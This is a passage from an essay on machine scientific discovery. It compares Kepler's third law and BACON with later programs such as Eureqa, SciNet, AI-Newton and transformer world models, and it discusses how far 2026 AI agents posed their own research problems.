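Bradshaw and colleagues called the third law "a product of pure Baconian induction", meaning that it came from the data without a theory. They argued that no theory of Kepler's day determined the law's form. Heeffer concludes that data-driven induction does not fit the discovery at all. He points out that Kepler believed God had arranged the universe by geometry and music, and that Kepler usually took a proportion from one of these and compared it with observations. In 1599, for example, Kepler calculated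 the sizes of the orbits from musical ratios. His value for Venus was within 3 per cent of the figure he had from observation, but his value for Jupiter was almost 10 per cent too small.

Both conclusions go beyond the evidence. In Kepler's account, the idea came first and the calculation second. This is closer to Heeffer's model than to BACON, where the calculation produces the idea. Kepler also calls the exponent 3/2 "sesquialterate", the word he uses for the musical interval of a fifth, so he may have been trying out familiar ratios. But Heeffer admits that nobody knows what suggested the idea on 8 March, and Kepler could have been comparing columns of numbers when it came to him.

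Kepler also expected some relation between distance and period. According to the Tufts notes, he had been looking for one since 1596 because he thought the Sun pushed the planets round. His first proposal, that a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its distance, did not quite fit. His theory about the Sun gave him a reason to compare distance with period, but it did not give him the exponent. Bradshaw and colleagues are therefore right about the form of the law, but calling the discovery "pure" induction leaves out that reason.

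Heeffer thinks the timing also counts against data-driven induction, since Kepler had had the necessary data for seventeen years. But Kepler had only Brahe's observations for that long, not the distances. According to the Tufts notes, he worked out the orbit of Venus in 1614 and finished those of Mercury, Jupiter and Saturn only in 1616. With the distances Heeffer quotes from Kepler's first book, published in 1596, D³/P² ranges from 0.80 for Mercury to 1.03 for Jupiter. A strict program would have rejected the law with those figures, and Kepler might have too. Better data could therefore explain why the law appeared in 1618 rather than 1600.

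In their 1987 book, Simon's group guessed that scientists spend only 1 to 10 per cent of their time getting from data to laws. Heeffer thought even 1 per cent was too high, but it is about right for Kepler's third law. Kepler worked for years to produce the columns of data, then took less than ten weeks to get from the idea to the law, and he had set the idea aside for much of that time.

### A rival formula for three planets

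Even if BACON took a route that Kepler never used, it could still be good at finding laws, so Heeffer has a separate argument about that. It concerns BACON's small table of three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. He points out that another formula fits these numbers exactly:

P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 0.6

He finds it suspicious that the program missed this "simpler" relation and found one with a cube and a square. He thinks this happened because its developers had set up the rules to find Kepler's law.

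The formula gives 1, 8 and 27, but this shows very little. Exactly one formula of the type aD² + bD + c fits any three points with different values of D, so Heeffer could have found one whatever the periods were. Because the formula has three adjustable numbers and there are only three planets, no planet is left to test it. Kepler's law has only one adjustable constant once the exponents are fixed, so one planet determines the constant and the other two can be used to test the law.

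The rival does not fit the real planets. It gives Mercury a period of −0.02 years, when the true figure is 0.24. It is within 2 per cent for Jupiter and Saturn, but this is because their distances are near two of the values used to construct it. For Uranus, which was unknown in Kepler's time, it gives 94 years instead of 84.

(The three invented planets are less arbitrary than they look. Kepler explains how to use his law with an example of two planets that have periods of 27 and 8 and distances of 9 and 4. He already knew the law by then, as did BACON's authors when they made up their table.)

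Heeffer's suspicion about the rules is partly justified, since this law was one of those used to develop them. But every search must favor some formulas over others, because infinitely many fit any finite table, and BACON also found Black's law by favoring products and ratios.

Ptolemy's formula for refraction is a more serious problem for BACON than Heeffer's rival formula. It fits eight measurements exactly with only two adjustable numbers, so it passes the test that Heeffer's formula fails. A program would be right to report it as a regularity in the table, even though it is not the correct law of refraction.

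### When a pattern is a law

Heeffer's other example is the Titius–Bode rule, an eighteenth-century formula for the distances of the planets from the Sun. The distance in astronomical units is 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0 for Mercury, 1 for Venus, and then doubles for each step outwards. This gives 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.6 for the first four planets, whose actual distances are 0.39, 0.72, 1.00 and 1.52.

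The rule also made successful predictions. It gives 19.6 for the next planet beyond Saturn, and Uranus, discovered in 1781, is at 19.2. It also gives 2.8 for the gap between Mars and Jupiter, where astronomers found Ceres at 2.77 in 1801. But it gives 38.8 for Neptune, which is at 30.1. Predicting new cases is a better test of a rule than fitting old ones, but two successful predictions were not enough to show that this rule held generally.

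How closely a pattern fits is no guide either. Kepler's main aim in his book was to find musical ratios among the planets. He tried the periods, which gave none, then the distances and the lengths of the planets' daily paths, and finally the daily motions as seen from the Sun. Mars at its fastest moves 38′1″ a day and the Earth at its slowest 57′3″, a ratio of almost exactly 2 to 3. The error is about 0.04 per cent, far smaller than some of the errors in his third law, yet astronomers kept the third law and abandoned the musical ratios. Kepler compared so many pairs, and would accept so many intervals, that a few near-perfect matches were to be expected.

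Heeffer answers that a law has to fit into a wider theory. Newton's theory of gravitation implies that P² is proportional to D³ divided by the combined mass of the Sun and the planet. Kepler's version is nearly true because the Sun is so much heavier than any planet. Newton's theory also explains why Kepler's law should hold for undiscovered planets. No such theory supports the Titius–Bode rule.

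This is a reasonable account of why we now call the third law a law, but it is too strict as a test of discovery. According to the Tufts notes, people began to call Kepler's results "laws" only after Newton published in 1687. If a pattern needs a correct theory behind it to count as a law, Kepler did not discover a law in 1618 either, and BACON did no worse than he did.

Kepler looked for reasons to think the pattern was more than a coincidence, which BACON could not do. He tried to derive it from a magnetic force that weakens with distance from the Sun, but to get the exponent right he had to assume, without independent evidence, that a planet's density falls with the square root of its distance. He found better evidence in the four moons of Jupiter that Galileo had recently discovered. They circle a different body and had played no part in finding the law, and they obeyed it to within about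 30 per cent on the rough figures then available.

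## Can a program find its own variables?

Kepler spent years turning positions in the sky into distances from the Sun, whereas BACON was given those distances. Several more recent programs start with data closer to raw observations, though they differ a lot in how much people give them.

AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program from 2020, is given the most information at the start. In the run on the law of gravitation that Battleday and Gershman describe, it received a table with one column for force and nine for the masses of two bodies, their positions in three dimensions and Newton's gravitational constant. It also received each quantity's physical units. Battleday and Gershman object that Newton had to think of a gravitational constant and decide that nothing else mattered. In their view, a table like this belongs to "quite an advanced stage of problem solving".

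### Physics in the scoring rule

The claim that a program found physical laws without being given any physics goes back to Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. They used motion tracking to record a pendulum, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), and cars sliding between springs on an air track. Their program, which became Eureqa, searched these recordings for equations. They reported that it found the laws of energy "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

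BACON looked for combinations of variables that stay constant, but Schmidt and Lipson saw that this is not enough. The expression sin²x + cos²x equals 1 whatever x is, so it reveals nothing about a pendulum. They therefore scored each candidate by how well it predicts the change in one variable relative to another, which this expression cannot do. If a pendulum's weight moves on the circle x² + y² = 1, then for a very small movement from x = 0.6 and y = −0.8, y should rise about 0.75 times as much as x, which can be checked against the recording.

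People still had considerable influence over the result. Given only positions, the program found the pendulum's circle. With velocities as well, it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found an equation of motion. Schmidt and Lipson acknowledged that one can partly control the type of law by choosing the variables. When they supplied recordings of only wild, chaotic swings of the double pendulum, the program settled on conservation of angular momentum, which is only approximately true there. It found the exact energy law after they added gentler swings. At the end of each run, they chose the final equation by hand from a list of about ten.

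Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, found a deeper problem in the scoring rule. For systems with more than two variables, the published rule compares the recorded ratio x′/y′ with

(f_y + f_x · x′/y′) ÷ (f_x + f_y · y′/x′)

Here x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y change in the recording, and f_x and f_y measure how much the candidate f changes with each. Multiplying the denominator by x′/y′ gives the numerator, so the expression equals x′/y′ for any f. Every candidate gets a perfect score because the prediction already includes the recorded ratio.

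Schmidt and Lipson could not have obtained their results with that rule, so Hillar and Sommer worked out what they had probably used. For the position x, velocity v and acceleration a of one moving part, a good candidate would have to satisfy

v · f_x + a · f_v = 0

For a single pendulum, the test requires only that f stay constant over time, which hardly counts as hidden knowledge of physics. With several moving parts, the effects of each part's position and velocity must also cancel separately. Energy passes this test because of Hamilton's equations, which are a reformulation of Newtonian mechanics. The total momentum of two cars joined by a spring is also constant, but it fails the test because each car's momentum changes.

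Reversing one sign in the rule makes it express Newton's second law for some systems. The rule can then find a system's Lagrangian (kinetic energy minus potential energy), but not a double pendulum's. Schmidt and Lipson found the double pendulum's energy rather than its Lagrangian, which is good evidence for the reconstruction. Hillar and Sommer first made their criticism in *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal. *Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment.

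If the reconstruction is right, the program deserves credit for finding the formula for each system's energy, but the scoring rule had already specified what kind of formula to look for.

### Gravitation from thirty years of orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) stated their physical assumptions. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They used the first thirty years to train a neural network, a program that adjusts many internal numbers to reduce its errors.

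The network calculates an interaction for each of the 465 pairs of bodies. To get a body's acceleration, it adds up the interactions acting on that body and divides the total by a number specific to that body. This is Newton's second law, with the interaction as the force and the number as the mass. Lemos and colleagues also built in Newton's third law by making the two interactions in each pair equal and opposite. Together, the two laws make it possible to infer masses. If two bodies pull on each other equally and one accelerates a thousand times less, it must be a thousand times as massive.

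They also built in two symmetries. The network received only the bodies' positions relative to one another, so the solar system's location in space could not affect its output. During training, they rotated the data at random, which trained the network to treat all directions alike.

The remaining task was to find how the force depends on the masses and the distance. The network had learned this as a large set of numbers that nobody could interpret, so Lemos and colleagues applied PySR, the symbolic regression program, to 500 of its outputs. The best formula it found was Newton's law of gravitation. When they used this formula to estimate the masses again, the estimates matched the true masses almost perfectly.

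The program therefore found both the form of the law and the masses, much as BACON.4 found intrinsic properties. People supplied the assumptions that each body has a mass and that forces act between pairs of bodies. Lemos and colleagues argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions, and they regard their method as a tool for scientists rather than a replacement for them.

They describe the data as observations, but the half-hourly positions of Saturn's moons, given relative to the solar system's centre of mass, come from NASA's HORIZONS service. It calculates them from orbits that astronomers have fitted to observations with the help of gravitational theory. Like Kepler's distances, the positions are the product of a model.

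### Compressing observations into a few numbers

Another group of programs searches for the variables themselves. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes SciNet, a neural network with a bottleneck in the middle. The first half of the network compresses observations into a few numbers. The second half has to answer a question about the system from those numbers alone, such as where a pendulum will be in ten seconds. The numbers must therefore contain information useful for answering the question, which makes them candidates for variables.

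When trained on data from a damped pendulum, SciNet stored the frequency in one number and the damping in another, and left a third unused. It could separate the two because they varied independently in the training examples. Iten and colleagues left the case where such quantities vary together for future work.

In their best-known example, they gave SciNet the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, at weekly intervals over Copernicus's lifetime, and trained it to predict later directions. The two numbers it stored were combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Iten and colleagues concluded that the network had switched to a Sun-centred description without being told to.

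Iten and colleagues had given the network a strong hint, however, by letting it update each stored number only by adding a constant at every step. Seen from the Earth, Mars speeds up, slows down and sometimes moves backwards, so its direction does not change by a constant amount. The angles seen from the Sun do in this data set, because the researchers simulated the orbits as circles. The real Mars's angle around the Sun changes about 45 per cent faster at the planet's closest point to the Sun than at its farthest, so the rule would not have held exactly for Kepler's observations.

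Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, removed the hint about constant steps and let their network learn how the numbers change. The network still found combinations of the two angles that changed at constant rates. This answers the objection about the update rule, though their simulated planets also moved at a constant rate.

People also supplied the name "Sun-centred". In a simplified version of Ptolemy's system, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre moves round the Earth on a large one. The angle along the large circle equals the angle of Mars as seen from the Sun, and the angle along the small circle equals the Earth's plus half a turn. The same two numbers therefore describe an Earth-centred system equally well. SciNet found a good pair of variables, but nothing in it represents Copernicus's claim that the Sun is at the centre.

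Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, supplied even less. Their program received videos of physical systems, from double pendulums to flames, and worked out how many variables each system needs and what those variables might be. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a method of this kind. One network compresses each piece of video into a list of 64 numbers. An algorithm then treats the lists as points and estimates how many independent numbers they contain from how quickly the count of neighboring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the count if the points lie along a line and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. A second network compresses the 64 numbers to the estimated number of variables.

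The number of variables is a real finding, and for flames people couldn't have looked it up in a textbook. The variables themselves are harder to use. If an angle and a speed describe a pendulum, so do their sum and difference, and nothing in particular leads a network to the pair that physicists use. People can compare the network's numbers with known quantities for a pendulum, but they may have no such quantities for a flame. Iten and colleagues make a related point when they call the standard for a good representation "a choice we have to make".

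These programs weaken Vulpiani and Baldovin's claim that only intuition or prior understanding can suggest the right variables. People still chose what to film and when to stop, but they did not have to give the program a pendulum's angle as a variable.

### How AI-Newton forms concepts

AI-Newton produces concepts that people can read. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) describe it as deriving physical laws without supervision or prior physical knowledge. They tested it on 46 simulated mechanics experiments in which balls collided, hung from springs, slid down inclined planes or orbited one another. The simulation added random errors to every measurement.

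The program starts with measurements of a ball's position, its distance from other objects, a spring's length and the time on a clock. It is also given a description of how each experiment is put together, such as which spring is attached to which ball. It can add, subtract, multiply, divide, raise to a whole-number power, and calculate how quickly one quantity changes with another. It does not start with velocity, mass, force or energy.

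Each round of work has four steps:

1. The program selects one experiment and a few concepts, favouring those that have recently led to discoveries and those it has rarely tried.
2. It searches for a combination that stays constant or equals zero throughout the experiment. It also tries to repair general laws that fail there by adding a simple term.
3. It discards any result that follows from laws it already has.
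4. It turns useful constants into new concepts, and proposes a result as a general law if it also holds in several other experiments.

Mass is an example. When a ball hangs at rest from a spring, the spring's stretch stays constant, so the program can make it a concept. A different ball stretches the same spring by a different amount, so the concept is a property of the ball. The program also stores the procedure for finding any ball's mass, which is to hang the ball from this standard spring and measure the stretch. BACON.4 gave a wire a number in a similar way, but AI-Newton can use its number in completely different experiments.

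Suppose two balls stretch the spring by 1 and 2 units. The first ball, moving at a speed of 3, hits the second, which is at rest. The first bounces back at a speed of 1, and the second moves off at a speed of 2. Mass times speed squared adds up to 9 before the collision and to 1 + 8 = 9 afterwards. This sum is twice the kinetic energy, and the program can propose that it is always conserved.

The proposal fails for a ball that oscillates on a spring. If the ball has a mass of 1, its speed squared might be 4 when the spring is unstretched, 3 at a stretch of 0.5, and 0 at a stretch of 1. Adding four times the square of the stretch gives 4 each time, which rescues the law. AI-Newton found the energy stored in a spring through a repair of this kind. It then did the same for gravity near the ground and for gravity between planets, and arrived at the conservation of energy. A similar series of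 repairs led to Newton's second law. (Its versions differ from the textbook ones by a factor of 2.)

In ten test runs of up to 1,200 rounds, the program found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average, in an order that varied from run to run. The important discoveries did not depend on one cleverly chosen experiment. When Fang and colleagues left out experiments at random, the program still made these discoveries unless the missing experiments were very simple ones, such as a single ball on a spring.

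AI-Newton takes over much more of the choice of quantities than BACON.4 did. But several important choices were still human:

- **The objects.** People declared that the world contains balls and springs, and the program could recognise the same ball in two experiments.
- **The experiments.** Fang and colleagues generated the data by solving the known equations for ideal systems, such as perfectly elastic collisions. SINDy, working from film of real falling balls, had to cope with air resistance.
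- **The operations.** Velocity is one step away for a program that can calculate rates of change, an operation that mathematicians developed in the seventeenth century, partly to describe motion.
- **The rule for concepts.** People decided that a quantity deserves a name if it stays constant, which is a lesson from the later history of physics.

The rule for concepts matters a great deal, as AI-Newton's treatment of mass shows. The program can also define mass by how quickly a ball oscillates on a spring. The two definitions correspond to gravitational and inertial mass. Because they always agree, the program deletes one as redundant. Einstein thought this agreement needed an explanation, and it became one of the starting points for general relativity, his theory of gravitation.

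### Orbits without gravitation

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts planetary motion well must have found the right variables internally. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions, and gave it no laws of motion. It predicted the next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

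They then trained the model further, on a small number of correct examples, to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy for a model that already described orbits in terms of masses and distances, but the model's predictions were poor. When they used PySR to look for a formula that fit the predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of the five formulas, the force did not depend on distance. PySR found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

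The test was a little unfair because the simulated planets did not pull on one another. A planet's own mass therefore had almost no effect on its path, and the transformer could hardly have inferred it. But a model that had learned the inverse-square law and lacked only the masses should still have predicted forces that fall with the square of the distance.

Vafa and colleagues contrast their result with the success of Lemos and colleagues, who built in Newton's laws of motion. The two studies also differ in their data and type of network, so the comparison is an imperfect removal test, and the missing laws may not fully explain the transformer's failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed. According to its subtitle, "inductive biases guide learned world models". An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that favors some solutions over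 others.

A related experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right ones. The models apparently grouped positions by which moves could come next, which was all they had needed to predict. Nobody supplied these categories, and they were good enough for the training task but much less useful for new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

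Kepler, like the transformer, could predict orbits without a law of gravitation, so the transformer's failure to find one does not put it below every human discoverer. But the failure shows that accurate predictions are poor evidence that a program has found variables like ours.

### Categories learned from text

A language model, by contrast, starts with too many of our variables, because it learns from text in which scientists have already sorted the world into planets, elements, forces and genes. Nobody has to draw up a table for it, and its training text usually includes the famous laws as well.

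A language model's rediscovery of a known law is almost worthless as evidence that it can discover one. Qin and Simon's participants could not tell that Kepler's numbers were about planets, but a language model might well recognise 0.387, 0.724 and 1.000 as the distances of Mercury, Venus and the Earth from the Sun, and recall the law rather than find it. Changing the numbers would help only a little, since a model that has learned many laws of the form D³/P² will try that form early. Even if the model did search for the law, nobody could easily tell how much of the search came from memory.

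A new result does not have this problem, because a model cannot recall a law that nobody has written down. But the model may still describe the result entirely in existing categories, as human scientists often do, so a new result need not involve a new representational choice.

One way to make rediscovery useful again is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed such a test. It would limit a model's training to what people knew in 1911, then check whether the model could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

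The date, 1911, is well chosen because nobody had yet proposed that gravity is the curvature of space and time, an idea Einstein began to develop in 1912. Physicists already had special relativity and knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces, and Einstein had argued that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. A model that passed would therefore have made a representational choice, starting from roughly the same categories as Einstein.

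The test would be easy to spoil. A modern preface to an old book, or a wrongly dated scan, could let later physics into the training text. The instructions could give away the answer. Asking for a theory in which gravity bends space would supply the idea the model is supposed to find, and even asking for a new theory of gravity would reveal which problem to work on. If the model produced a thousand theories and a physicist picked out the one that looked like Einstein's, the physicist would deserve much of the credit for recognising it. A better test would fix the instructions and the method of selection in advance, and would be repeated with models trained up to several different dates. If a model succeeded with a cut-off of 1900, before special relativity, a leak would be a likely explanation.

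In *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) tested whether a system could find good questions about the atmospheres of planets around other stars, using evidence from papers published by the end of 2020. The system extracted claims from the papers and looked for pairs that might be in tension. A human reviewer checked 16 of these pairs and found only one real contradiction. With some human editing, the system then produced ten questions, which Mao compared with papers from 2021 to 2026. Researchers had answered two and partly addressed seven, and one was still open. One of the answers overturned a published claim that the planet HD 209458 b has unusually little water.

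This is a promising way to evaluate questions, but it falls far short of the 1911 test. The cut-off applied to the papers but not, as far as Mao describes, to the training of the language model that extracted the claims and phrased the questions. One question is whether the James Webb Space Telescope has confirmed predictions made before its launch, which did not happen until December 2021, so later knowledge evidently affected at least the wording. Mao also does not compare the questions with others chosen at random from the same field, many of which later papers would probably have addressed too. All ten questions also use categories that astronomers already had.

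A program can also avoid later knowledge by learning from no text, but then people have to write down the relevant ideas. *How are scientific concepts birthed?* takes this approach to Einstein's earlier discovery that time is relative. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had used a quantity called "local time" as a mathematical convenience. The program has to find eight steps from there to the conclusion that local time is real. One of its rules, for "concept change", allows something with both artificial and empirical origins to receive both labels. In tests without extra hints, two of the three search methods rarely succeeded, so the search was not trivial. But people wrote the concept-change rule after studying how Einstein changed this concept.

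### Who posed the problems in 2026?

In 2024, Battleday and Gershman judged that algorithms could not yet pose scientific problems. They wrote that algorithms could not make even the modest conceptual steps that graduate students regularly take, let alone produce revolutions like Einstein's.

The most famous AI results of 2026 do not directly contradict them, because people had posed the problems long before. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) recount two of these results in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked a Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that certain points all lie on one line. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas and proved that over 66 per cent of the points do, compared with a previous record of about 42 per cent. In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents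 proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

In the first case, the employee left every mathematical choice to the model, including the decision to prove a partial result. Mathematicians had already been working on that proportion for decades, though. People condensed the finished argument and checked it for gaps.

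The human contribution to the second result is disputed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method to construct such breakdowns with irregular forces. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with AI agents, had extended it to smooth forces for related equations. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts. As in the enzyme dispute, ruling out a leak of prompts does not settle whether people who knew the approach was promising chose the target.

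Gusev and Bernal Neira's own experiment is more relevant to Battleday and Gershman's claim. They gave groups of agents a short description of a topic, or in some cases a whole field, along with papers, computing tools and an instruction to make real and useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and had proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a proof assistant had verified some of the results.

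These agents chose their own problems within the areas they were given, so Battleday and Gershman's claim no longer holds for the ordinary work of a graduate student. Someone still had to choose the areas and the first papers, and to say that progress should be "useful". But a supervisor does much the same for a new student, and we do not usually deny the student credit because of that.

It is harder to tell whether any of these systems introduced a new concept. Long proofs often need new definitions, so the agents very probably invented some. But a definition that serves one proof is a smaller achievement than a concept such as specific heat, which changed how other people described heat. Gusev and Bernal Neira report no such concept, and they describe much of their agents' output as the incremental advances that make up most scientific work. They released this output in September 2026,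 so other researchers have had little time to judge whether it contains ideas worth adopting.
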